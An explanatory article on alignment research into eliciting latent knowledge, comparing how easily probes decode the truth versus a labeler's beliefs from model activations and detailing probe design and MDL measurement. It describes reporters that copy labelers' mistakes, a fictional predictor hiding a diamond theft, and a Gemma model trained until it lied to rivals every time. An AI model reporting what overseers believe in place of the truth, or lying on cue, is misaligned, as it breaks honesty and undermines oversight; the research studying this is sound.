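# Measuring how cheaply truth and a labeler's beliefs can be decoded from language model activations

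## Truth and the labeler's belief as two things to decode

Many language models learn to answer questions partly from answers that human labelers supply. A model trained this way could learn to give the true answer or the answer the labeler believes, and the two agree wherever the labeler is right. The numbers a model computes while processing a question may contain both. Researchers look for each with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from those numbers, and they can compare how many bits, how many labels and how large a probe each one requires.

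The comparison between truth and the labeler's belief comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is based on the conjecture that, if training tends toward simple functions, a trained model's answers may end up matching whichever of the two is easier to decode.

### A question that people get wrong

Reno, Nevada, is more than two degrees of longitude west of San Diego, California. When the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego in 1978 to draw the direction to Reno from memory, most drew a line to the northeast. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) recounts Stevens and Coupe's explanation that people remember roughly where the states lie and which state each city is in, then infer the direction between two cities from the direction between their states.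 California is mostly west of Nevada, so anyone who knows this rule can predict that people will wrongly place Reno east of San Diego. According to *A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings*, participants who had to pick the more westerly cities from a list made many of the judgments correctly but still got this pair wrong.

Suppose such a person labels a thousand questions of this kind, and developers use the labels to train a reporter, the part of a system that turns what a model has computed into an answer. One possible reporter compares the longitudes of the two cities. Another compares their states, as the labeler does, and compares the cities themselves only when they are in the same state. Both give the same answer for Minneapolis and Chicago, because Illinois lies east of Minnesota just as Chicago lies east of Minneapolis. If every pair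 in the training set is like that one, the labels fit both reporters equally well, even though the two would disagree on the Reno question, which is not in the set.

Cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimizes, measures exactly how well the reporter fits the labels. It is the average of −log₂ *p* over the labels, where *p* is the probability that the reporter assigned to the label the person gave. Because the logarithm is base 2, the loss is in bits. It is also a message length, the average number of further bits per label that someone who has the questions and the reporter needs to reconstruct the labels. A reporter that guesses at fifty-fifty has a loss of 1 bit per label. Putting 0.99 on the right label reduces the loss to 0.0145 bits, while putting 0.99 on the wrong label raises it to 6.64 bits.

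If both reporters put 0.99 on their preferred answer, encoding a thousand error-free labels takes 14.5 bits with either one. If ten of the thousand labels are instead the labeler's mistaken answers on pairs like Reno and San Diego, encoding them all still takes 14.5 bits with the reporter that predicts the labeler, but about 81 with the truthful one. Lowering the truthful reporter's confidence would not help, since 0.99 is already the best constant confidence for a reporter that matches 99 in 100 labels. So the two reporters fit equally well only where the labeler makes no mistakes, and any systematic mistake favors the reporter that copies it.

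The same model can produce both correct information and a human-like error. Fulman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 14 questions about directions between cities, ten times each. GPT-4 was right 33 percent of the time on the seven questions where the positions of the larger regions containing the cities suggest the wrong direction, and 86 percent of the time on the other seven. When asked about Portland and Toronto, it gave the correct coordinates of both cities but got the direction wrong. These models are several generations old and their error rates are out of date, but the Toronto answer illustrates why it makes sense to look for truth and the labeler's belief separately inside a model.

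### The direct translator and the human simulator

The standard names for the two reporters come from the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory. Its *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in the first part of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans end with the diamond safe, but in others a thief puts a fake picture in front of the lens, so that the recording looks just as good. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict that recording correctly, and the problem is to train a reporter that reveals it.

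Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, graphs of variables in which some depend probabilistically on others. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. It searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to that location, which is what the human should believe. A *human simulator* uses only the recording and the plan, and sets the variable to what a human who saw them would believe.

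*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the report, describes two cases with identical camera recordings. The diamond is safe in the first case, but in the second someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both cases, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second. But people can reliably label only the situations they understand, and in those the two reporters behave identically and have the same loss. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses these terms as the starting point for a method that trains a model under evaluators of varying quality.

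A direct translator gives what the model represents as true, and the model can be mistaken. In the geographical example, the reporter that compares longitudes is therefore a direct translator only if the model represents the longitudes correctly. An experimenter has the correct answers to compare with, and these are close to what the model represents as true for questions that the model handles well, but not for others.

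### Why it might matter which is simpler

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters that lower the loss. When two reporters have the same loss, the biases of this procedure determine which one it finds, and there is evidence that one of these biases is toward simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to yes or no. They found a bias toward functions with short descriptions, strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complicated functions. If large language models share this bias, training is more likely to find the simpler of two equally accurate reporters.

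In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues give a reason to expect the direct translator to be simpler than the human simulator. The translator needs only a specification of how each human concept appears in the model, whereas the simulator needs the human's whole picture of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. Earlier that year, Christiano had argued the opposite in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He wrote that a model that has to predict people already contains machinery for doing so, which a reporter can reuse, while translation into human language may require something new. His post *a problem and three ideas* illustrates this with invented numbers: a world model of a trillion bits, plus 10,000 bits for a part that answers honestly or 1,000 bits for a part that predicts the human's answer. Under a prior that halves a function's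 probability with each additional bit, the 9,000-bit difference overwhelmingly favors predicting the human's answer. Christiano and colleagues concede in the 2021 report that direct translation could become arbitrarily complicated as a model's concepts move away from human ones, which is also why they object to simply penalizing complexity. These arguments don't settle which is simpler in an actual model, so it has to be measured.

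The effect of a difference in simplicity also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network in training as if it were minimizing the total number of bits needed to describe a function and then to encode the labels given that function. Only the bits for the labels grow as examples are added. The idea was tested on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and the digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks relied on color when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. Across this and a companion task, the dataset sizes at which the switch happened correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. These networks were trained from scratch on small image tasks, a setting very different from that of language models.

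Under this scheme, if the labels have no errors, the two reporters need the same number of bits per label, so the one with the shorter description has the shorter total at every dataset size. If one label in a hundred is wrong, as in the example above, the human simulator needs about 66 fewer bits per thousand labels. Even if its description were 9,000 bits longer, the reverse of what Christiano imagined, it would make up the difference after roughly 136,000 labels. *a problem and three ideas* argues, without figures, that even a small advantage in fit dominates if the dataset is large enough.

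The word "simple" needs care because it can describe either a class of functions or a single trained network. Classical learning theory includes proofs that when a learner chooses from a sufficiently restricted class of functions, its error on the training data is a good guide to its error on new data of the same kind. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that recent explanations of deep learning are based instead on properties of one trained network, such as a short description, and that no theorem connects these properties to good performance on new data. The worry about human simulators depends only on the weaker claim that training tends to find simple reporters, whether or not they answer well afterwards. The hope that an honest reporter will emerge because honesty is simple depends on that claim too, and also requires showing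 that honesty is the simpler option.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called the *activation*. Later layers build on the activations of earlier ones, so information about a word or sentence accumulates across layers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and uses the sum of the products as its prediction. For a yes-or-no label, it passes the sum through a function that converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights, not the model's.

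Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. They ran the names of nearly 30,000 places in the United States through the Llama-2 models and saved every layer's activation at the last token of each name. The predictions improved steadily through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, a probe a little past the middle layer accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to fit it. An experimenter could use probes like these to predict the longitudes of two distant cities and subtract them, which would usually show correctly which one is farther east.

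Gurnee and Tegmark stress that their probe's success does not imply that the model uses the coordinates for anything. They also describe how the probe could do well even if the model represents no coordinates. If the activation encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn a latitude for each country from its labels and put every place at the center of its country. A probe that did the same with American states would put Reno in the middle of Nevada and San Diego in the middle of California, which places Reno east of San Diego. Although fitted to true coordinates, it would make the same error as the people in the 1978 experiment.

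To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probe. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was, with 0.5 as chance. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The probe put the missing countries in about the right position relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents location itself and that the probe memorizes the conversion into degrees.

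AUROC is a common score for yes-or-no labels. It is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to give systematically wrong answers for one named persona. They prepared both the true answers and the persona's answers to the same questions, and scored some of their probes only on questions where the two disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 measured against the true answers means that the probe's scores separate the examples perfectly by the true answers, and 0 means that they separate them perfectly by the persona's answers.

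AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives every positive example 0.51 and every negative one 0.49 has an AUROC of 1, even though its cross-entropy loss is nearly a full bit per label. AUROC also doesn't reflect how many labels went into fitting the probe. It measures how well a finished probe separates the answers, which isn't enough to compare how easily truth and the labeler's belief can be decoded.

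### Computing, reading and learning to read

Decoding a quantity "cheaply" can mean three things, and a quantity may qualify in one sense but not another. The first is that the model needs little computation to produce the quantity, meaning few layers and parameters to get from the word "Reno" to a longitude, or from a question to what a labeler would think of it. The second is that a simple function can read the quantity from an activation. The third is that finding this function takes few labels, or few bits. Probes measure the second and third, but not how much computation the model used to produce the activation.

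A quantity can take a lot of computation to produce and still be easy to decode. Predicting whether a robbery will succeed might take most of the predictor's computation, after which a single weighted sum of an activation could give the answer. In the lowest layers, an activation does little more than identify the token. The name "Reno" is enough to look up the city's longitude, but a probe could only decode it there by storing a table of places and their longitudes. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes improved through the first half of the layers, which is consistent with the model gradually doing work that the probe would otherwise have to do.

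The amount of computation a probe does is also distinct from the number of labels needed to train it. Two linear probes on the same layer have the same number of weights and do the same arithmetic for each question, but one might become accurate after fifty labels and the other only after five thousand, for instance because the differences it relies on are small compared with other variation in the activations. Marty and colleagues define a simple function as one that a learner acquires from few examples. The 2021 report on latent knowledge discusses complexity and computation time as separate properties of a reporter, and neither is a count of labels. The report does give a practical reason to care about that count. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate any labeling error rate well below one in 10,000, and a reporter that needs more labels requires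 a lower error rate.

One quantity can take less computation than another even if a probe decodes both equally easily. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who sets up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves. Long afterwards, the screen rips in full view of the camera. A predictor that works forward through time computes whether the diamond is gone well before it computes whether a human will ever find out. By a late layer, both results may be equally easy to decode. Probes at every layer would show which result became decodable earlier. This would be some indirect evidence about the order in which the model computed them, but not about how much computation each one took.

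## Choosing labels and activations for a fair comparison

To compare how easily truth and a labeler's beliefs can be decoded, an experimenter needs two labels for each question. The *truth label* is the correct answer, and the *belief label* is the answer the labeler would give. The probes for both labels should use the same activations from the same questions, so that only the labels differ. Even then, one label can be easier to decode for reasons unrelated to the model. One answer may be more common than the other, or the labeler's mistakes may follow an unusually simple pattern.

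### Sources of belief labels

The easiest labeler to study is an invented one whose mistakes follow a written rule. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned *quirky models* to make systematic errors when the prompt names Bob and answer correctly when it names Alice. A short program can compute Bob's answer to any question, so the belief labels contain no noise and the experimenter can produce as many as needed. The addition dataset, *quirky_addition_increment0*, has 384,000 training examples, each with a truth label and a belief label. Bob is a reasonable stand-in for a labeler with one consistent misconception whose answers appear many times in the training data, but a poor one for people the model has learned about only from pretraining, because it learns Bob's mistakes entirely from fine-tuning.

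A weaker model can also serve as the labeler. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on 8,000 correctly labeled examples. They then used its predictions, on those examples and up to 50,500 new ones, as labels for training the much larger Llama-3 8B. The small model's mistakes don't come from a handwritten rule, and they probably cluster on the harder questions, so this labeler resembles a person who knows less than the model they supervise. But the larger model has no obvious reason to represent what this particular small model would answer. The small model is also likely to be more accurate on the 8,000 examples it trained on, so it is safer to take belief labels only from the new ones.

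Recorded human answers come closest to the original worry about human simulators. One example is the directions that people drew from San Diego to Reno. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses false statements that people of a particular historical era believed. These falsehoods sound plausible, so according to the paper, a probe may detect plausibility instead of belief. Mallen and Belrose also describe *sandwiching*, in which non-experts, or people working under a deliberate handicap, supervise a capable model. If experts know the answers to the same questions, this provides labels for both the truth and the supervisors' beliefs.

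Human answers are noisy because people misread questions and click the wrong button. If a labeler slips at random on 5 percent of questions, even a probe that decodes their beliefs perfectly will have an average loss of at least 0.29 bits per label. Truth labels from a good answer key don't have this noise, so belief would look harder to decode than it is. Asking the same people some questions twice gives an estimate of the noise. Taking the majority answer of several people reduces it, but the label then describes what a typical labeler believes, not what any one person does.

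### Bob's mistakes

Five of the 12 quirky datasets cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The other seven cover capitals, hemispheres, city populations, authors, science questions, review sentiment and natural language inference. Mallen and colleagues wanted Bob to make mistakes that a person might make.

In the inference dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts a second, the hypothesis. Bob answers "contradict" if the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "no" or "not", and "imply" otherwise. A hundred rows from the released collection, *Quirky Models and Datasets*, divide as follows.

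| Correct answer | Bob's answer | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imply | Imply | 69 | A man is playing an acoustic guitar, so a man plays guitar |
| Imply | Contradict | 10 | Two girls are walking on a wall beside grass, so they are not on the grass |
| Contradict | Imply | 12 | A man is talking on a bus, yet he is swimming in a pool |
| Contradict | Contradict | 9 | Musicians are playing to a crowd in the street, yet the street has no people |

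Negation carries some information about the right answer. The hypothesis contradicts the premise in 9 of the 19 rows where Bob sees a negation word, and in only 12 of the other 81. But Bob's answer does not depend on the premise.

In arithmetic, Bob's answer is the true one with its first digit raised by one, so he thinks 480 + 15,363 is 25,843 instead of 15,843. Applying this rule requires working out the true sum first.

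The two belief labels therefore differ in difficulty before any model is involved. In the language inference dataset, finding a word in one sentence is enough to predict Bob's answer, while finding the truth requires comparing two sentences. In the addition dataset, finding the true answer is a step toward finding Bob's. If belief were easier to decode in the first dataset and truth in the second, the error rules alone could explain it. A result would be more convincing if it held across many error rules, or if it took into account how hard each label is to predict from the text.

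### Common answers cost less

Suppose a fraction *q* of the labels are "yes". Someone who knows only this fraction can encode the labels at

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits each. This is the *entropy* of the labels. Labels that split 50/50 cost 1 bit each, and labels that split 80/20 cost 0.72. A thousand of the first kind cost 1,000 bits and a thousand of the second cost 722, before anyone has looked at an activation.

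In the table above, the truth labels split 79/21 and Bob's split 81/19, so their entropies are similar, at 0.74 and 0.70 bits. The entropies differ much more in the hemisphere dataset, which asks whether Bob thinks a place is in the northern hemisphere. With few exceptions, his answer in the released labels is yes for places in the western hemisphere. In a sample of about 100 rows, only 11 places are in the southern hemisphere, so the truth labels have an entropy of about 0.5 bits. Bob's labels split almost evenly and have an entropy of about 0.99 bits. A probe that ignored the activations and learned only how common each answer is would therefore encode the truth labels in about half as many bits as Bob's.

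So codelengths need to be compared with label entropy, but different ways of doing this can give different answers. Suppose one probe encodes 1,000 evenly split truth labels in 500 bits, and another encodes 1,000 belief labels with an 80/20 split in 300. Belief seems easier to decode by total codelength. Truth seems easier by bits saved relative to label entropy (500 against 422), but belief seems easier by the share of bits saved (58 percent against 50). The three measures always agree on which label is easier to decode when both labels split evenly, which is a good reason to choose questions that produce even splits.

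### Disagreements alone

Questions that the labeler gets wrong distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. But if the dataset contains only these questions, the belief label for a yes-or-no question is always the opposite of the truth label.

A linear probe gives "yes" the probability σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the activation, *w* the weights, *b* a constant called the offset, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Because σ(−*z*) = 1 − σ(*z*), reversing the signs of *w* and *b* swaps the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the labeler's belief is always the opposite of the truth, reversing the signs of a probe that predicts the truth gives one that predicts the belief with the same loss on every question. Fitting to the belief labels produces this reversed probe, with any number of labels, if it starts from zero weights and any penalty depends only on the size of the weights. The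 codelengths, the number of labels required, and the size of probe required will therefore be the same for truth and belief, whatever the model represents.

Keeping only the questions that the labeler answers correctly has the same effect, because the two labels are then identical. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and shows how misleading it can be. In its experiments, a model learned a secret bit and had to report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. On ally trials, the truth and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a probe fitted to either has the same labels. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC against the truth and its AUROC against the prescribed answer must sum to one.

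Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The truth could still be decoded from its activations on rival trials, where probes fitted on ally and rival trials together reached an AUROC of 1.000 against the truth. On the same activations, probes fitted only on ally trials averaged 0.006 against the truth and 0.994 against the prescribed answer. The jointly fitted probes had about twice as many examples and needed truth labels for rival trials, so including trials where the two labels differ may not account for all of the improvement.

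Mallen and colleagues can safely score probes on disagreements alone because they fit the probes on other questions. This becomes a problem when the probe is also trained on the disagreements, as it must be to measure how hard the labels are to learn.

### Balancing the four combinations

A sample should therefore contain agreements and disagreements in equal numbers. If both labels split evenly and agree on a fraction *a* of the questions, someone who knows the truth label can encode the belief label in H(*a*) bits instead of 1. At 78 percent agreement, the rate in the table above, this comes to 0.76 bits, so a probe that had found only the truth would shorten the encoding of the belief labels by about a quarter. This reduction disappears only when *a* is one half, which means that each of the four combinations of truth and belief makes up a quarter of the sample.

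In such a sample, the two labels are independent and each has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A probe that saves bits on the belief labels must therefore be using something besides the truth. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design for a different purpose. It appends "True" or "False" to a model's answers, balances the four combinations of appended word and correctness, and has the probe predict whether the word is correct. Neither the answer nor the word alone is enough to predict this label.

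Addition can't fill all four cells as it stands, because Bob's sum always differs from the true one. A stated sum can match the true sum, Bob's sum or neither, as with 98,682 + 3,101 = 291,783, but it can't match both. Taking a third of the questions from each possible cell would give both labels the same entropy, 0.92 bits, but knowing one label would still reduce the uncertainty about the other by 0.25 bits. One solution is to have Bob make his mistake only when some cue is present, such as an odd first number. The four cells are then filled equally if half the questions show the true sum and half show Bob's raised sum, with the cue present in half of each group. However, this changes what has to be decoded, because Bob now accepts a sum if it is correct and the cue is absent, or if it is incorrect and the cue is present. A linear probe can't compute this from separate representations of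 the truth and the cue, so it will succeed only if the model has already combined them.

Balancing truth against the labeler's belief also doesn't control for the model's own judgment of which answers are correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that correct answers are usually also the ones that the model judges correct. When the model's judgments were confidently wrong, probes fitted to correctness often ranked wrong answers that it judged correct above right answers that it judged incorrect. An experimenter who wants the truth label to stand for what the model represents as true should therefore check how accurately the model answers the questions in each cell. If its accuracy is much higher in one cell than in another, the comparison won't be fair even with equal numbers of questions.

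### What rebalancing distorts

One way to balance the cells is to discard questions until every cell is as small as the smallest. Of the 100 inference rows above, 36 would remain. In the hemisphere sample, only three places are both southern and western, so a balanced set of 1,000 would require starting with more than 8,000 questions. Some datasets are too small for this. The dataset *quirky_nli_bob_easy*, a subset of easier inference questions, has 1,401 training examples, and about 500 would remain if its cells had the proportions in the table.

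The remaining questions also differ from the original ones. In the inference sample, the share of hypotheses with negation words rises from 19 to 50 percent. The three places in both the southern and western hemispheres are all in South America, so balancing the hemisphere data means drawing a quarter of the sample largely from one continent. A probe could then do well by recognizing Spanish or Portuguese names.

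Discarding examples to balance a dataset can make decoding look easier than it is. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans. Men's brains are larger on average, so they removed people from the sample to balance it for brain size. Performance was better than it should have been, and they used simulations to trace this to a tendency to remove the people who were hard to classify. Choosing examples at random within each cell, without regard to how a probe performs on them, reduces this danger. Repeating the selection several times shows how much the result depends on which examples were kept.

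Copying rare questions instead of discarding common ones can also shorten the code without making the label easier to decode, because a probe that has learned from a question can predict an exact copy using almost no bits. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares copying and discarding with a third method, which statistically removes the influence of the unwanted variable. It also repeats the analysis with that variable in place of the input or the label, to check whether the correction worked. The corresponding check here is to predict each label from the other after balancing, which should do no better than guessing.

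A balanced sample also differs from the labels that would train a reporter. Most human labelers are right far more than half the time, so the labeler's belief would match the truth in most training examples. Codelength on the balanced sample indicates how easily a probe can decode each quantity, but an experimenter who wants the codelength of the labels in an actual training set has to measure it on the original mix of agreements and disagreements.

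### Layer, token position and prompt

The choice of layer can favor one label. If an experimenter picks the layer where the truth probe does best and measures how hard both labels are to decode there, truth has an advantage. Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on questions from the trusted persona. An experimenter comparing two labels could apply this rule to each one separately, using data set aside for choosing layers, but reporting results for both labels at every layer is more informative. In Jayabahu's experiments with Gemma-2-9B, a probe decoded a secret bit perfectly by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe did no better than chance through layer 16 and reached a perfect score only later. Similarly, a prompt that mentions what the labeler thinks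 but leaves the model to work out the truth would make the labeler's belief easier to decode.

Token position also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) moved a truth probe from the last token of a statement to the token that ends the speaker's turn. The probe's AUROC on models playing personas that say false things rose from 0.628 to 0.900. Counting back from the end of the prompt doesn't guarantee comparable positions in different models. Jayabahu notes that Llama's chat format puts more tokens before the answer than Gemma's does.

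Mallen and colleagues take activations either at the last token of the prompt or from *contrast pairs*, two copies of the prompt with different answers attached. At the last token, the activation also reflects the word the model is about to produce. For a quirky model, that word matches the belief label if the prompt names Bob and the truth label if it names Alice. The released collection stores each question once with each name and gives both labels each time, so an experimenter can use the two names equally often or report them separately. Both versions of a question should go into the same training or test set, or the probe will be tested on questions it has already seen.

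Experimenters can also separate the answer from the word that expresses it. Jayabahu drew two new letters for each trial to stand for the two values of the bit. Some of the quirky addition prompts end with "ain't" and offer "right" and "wrong" as completions, so Bob accepts a sum by saying "wrong".

An activation can reflect the persona's name only if the name has already appeared, because these models compute each activation from the current and earlier tokens. The inference prompts begin with the name, so every later activation can reflect it. Some addition prompts give the sum first and then add "according to Bob". The activation at the last digit of such a sum can't reflect the name, so a probe can decode Bob's answer there only if the model has computed answers for both personas or the probe computes Bob's answer itself.

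Instructions also matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares the weights of truth probes fitted with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For factual recall, the two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, although differently worded instructions gave similar weights. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a probe fitted on plain text to statements in a chat format. The probe scored close to the reported ceiling for that format, about 0.98. However, a good AUROC after such a change of format would not guarantee a short code. If the new format raised or lowered all the scores by the same amount, their order would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong and the codelength would increase.

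Both probes should be fitted and tested on the same mixture of prompts. But a difference in probe results between two prompts need not mean that the model represents something differently. Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each of 14 system prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with a single probe fitted on another prompt. On one of the 14, both probes were perfectly accurate on ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 against the truth, while the single probe scored 0.986.

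### Baselines

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about either label than the text does, but they can make a label easier to decode. Comparing the activation probe with a baseline probe that uses only simple features of the text, such as which words occur in it, gives an idea of how much easier.

Garg (2026) applied baselines of this kind to several well-known probing results in *How High Is 0.6?*. On most of the datasets he examined, predicting whether a statement was true from its words and letter sequences was about as accurate as guessing. On two that compare the sizes of numbers, it was 97 to 99 percent accurate, so a good probe score on those shows little. A baseline trained on the two number datasets was no better than chance at judging Spanish–English translations, while probes on activations reached 97 percent. He also found that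 the letter sequences in place names account for 61 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Spelling alone should therefore reveal a good deal about both labels in the hemisphere data.

Word counts should predict Bob's answers in language inference almost perfectly, because his rule is about words. Suppose, hypothetically, that encoding his labels takes 0.2 bits each given word counts and 0.15 given activations, while the truth labels take 0.95 and 0.4. Bob's beliefs then take fewer bits to decode from activations than the truth does, but mostly because of his rule. The model's processing has done far more to make the truth accessible, reducing the total by 0.55 bits per label compared with 0.05 for Bob's beliefs. Both the bits needed given activations and the reduction from the word-count baseline are worth reporting, because the first bears on which reporter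 would be simpler to train and the second shows what the model contributes.

An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights provides a stricter comparison. Its activations still depend on which words are in the prompt, and Garg cites earlier work in which probes on random networks were highly accurate. A probe on such a network should detect the word "not" much more easily than the sum of two five-digit numbers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines three checks with the same classifier and data split: a probe on word features, a probe on a random projection of the activations, and a probe fitted after shuffling the training labels. If the shuffled-label probe does better than chance on new examples, the procedure is flawed.

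*Control labels* test how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. The experimenter assigns an arbitrary answer to each item, such as a city, and uses the same answer wherever the item appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing each item's answer. If the sample is balanced, the control labels should also split evenly, so that they have the same entropy as the truth and belief labels, 1 bit.

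## Measuring description length with a probe

A good probe can encode balanced yes-or-no labels in less than 1 bit each, but finding the probe takes effort too. *Minimum description length* (MDL) probing measures both the length of the encoded labels and this effort in bits. Voita and Titov introduced it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) to study how language models represent grammar. It needs only activations and labels, so it works just as well for truth and belief.

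### The transmission game

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations for the same *n* questions, in the same order. Only the sender has the labels, and must send them to the receiver in as few bits as possible. They can agree beforehand on anything that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the form of the probe and how to train it.

Suppose first that they already share a finished probe. For each activation *x*ᵢ, it gives a probability *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) to each possible label. Multiplying these gives a probability *P* for each possible sequence of *n* labels. The sender needs a different binary string for each sequence, and the receiver must be able to tell where the string ends. Not all the strings can be short. A string of *ℓ* bits uses up a share 2^(−*ℓ*) of the available room, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. If each sequence gets a string of −log₂ *P* bits,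 its share is exactly *P*, and the shares add up to 1. No other choice of lengths is shorter on average if the probe's probabilities are correct. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the codelength is

*L*ₚ = −log₂ *P* = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

which is *n* times the cross-entropy loss. Rounding to whole bits adds at most one bit for the entire sequence, as Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out. Nobody has to construct the strings, because the experimenter only wants to know their length.

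The total description length has to include the bits needed to send the probe, because a probe fitted to the labels contains information about them. If those bits weren't counted, a probe that had memorized every label would make the labels seem to take no bits to send. Sending the probe's weights directly takes far too many bits. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, which take 131,104 bits at 32 bits each, while sending 1,600 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,600 bits.

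*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family of probability distributions, such as all linear probes, does not determine a code the way a single distribution does. A *universal code* solves this problem by combining the family into one distribution, whose codelength is close to that of the member that turns out to fit the labels best. Voita and Titov use two such codes.

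### The variational code

The variational code sends the probe's weights, but only as precisely as the labels require. The sender and receiver agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights that they choose before looking at any labels. The sender then fits a second distribution, β, to the labels. It usually has a separate bell curve for each weight, narrow if the weight's exact value matters and wide if it doesn't. The codelength is

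*L*(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) + E over θ ~ β of [−Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)],

where θ stands for a set of weights drawn from β and E for the average over such draws. The second term is the cost of the labels. The first is the cost of the probe, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of β from the prior:

KL(β ‖ α) = E over θ ~ β of [log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ)].

Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If β has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to describe. Reducing β's standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. If the weight makes no difference to the predictions, β can equal the prior and the weight takes no bits. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore take few bits to describe if few of the weights affect its predictions.

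The divergence is a message length because of a trick known as *bits back*. The sender draws a set of weights from β, using part of some other message as the random bits for the draw, and encodes the weights using the prior. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, they can repeat the sender's fit to find β and work out which bits produced the draw. The receiver has then recovered that part of the other message too, so those bits don't count toward the probe's description length.

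To compute this code, an experimenter gives each weight a mean and a spread, draws new weights at every training step, and minimizes the whole codelength instead of only the loss on the labels. Voita and Titov used a method for shrinking networks from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017). Its priors favor removing entire neurons, so the fitted probe also shows how large a network is needed to predict the labels.

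### The online code

The online code never sends any weights. The sender and receiver agree on the form of the probe, the training procedure, a random seed and a series of cut points *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*_S = *n*. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first *t*₁ labels at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. For yes-or-no labels this is 1 bit.
2. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. Because they use the same seed, they get the same probe.
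3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with that probe, at −log₂ *p* bits per label.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until no labels remain.

If θₛ stands for the weights after training on the first *t*ₛ labels, the total is

*L*(online) = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ over *s* from 1 to *S* − 1 of Σ over *i* from *t*ₛ + 1 to *t*ₛ₊₁ of log₂ *p*_θₛ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

In practice, the experimenter repeatedly trains a probe on the labels so far and adds its loss on the next block to a running total. Each probe is tested on labels it was not trained on, so memorizing labels lowers the total only if later examples resemble earlier ones. The total is roughly the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss against the number of training labels.

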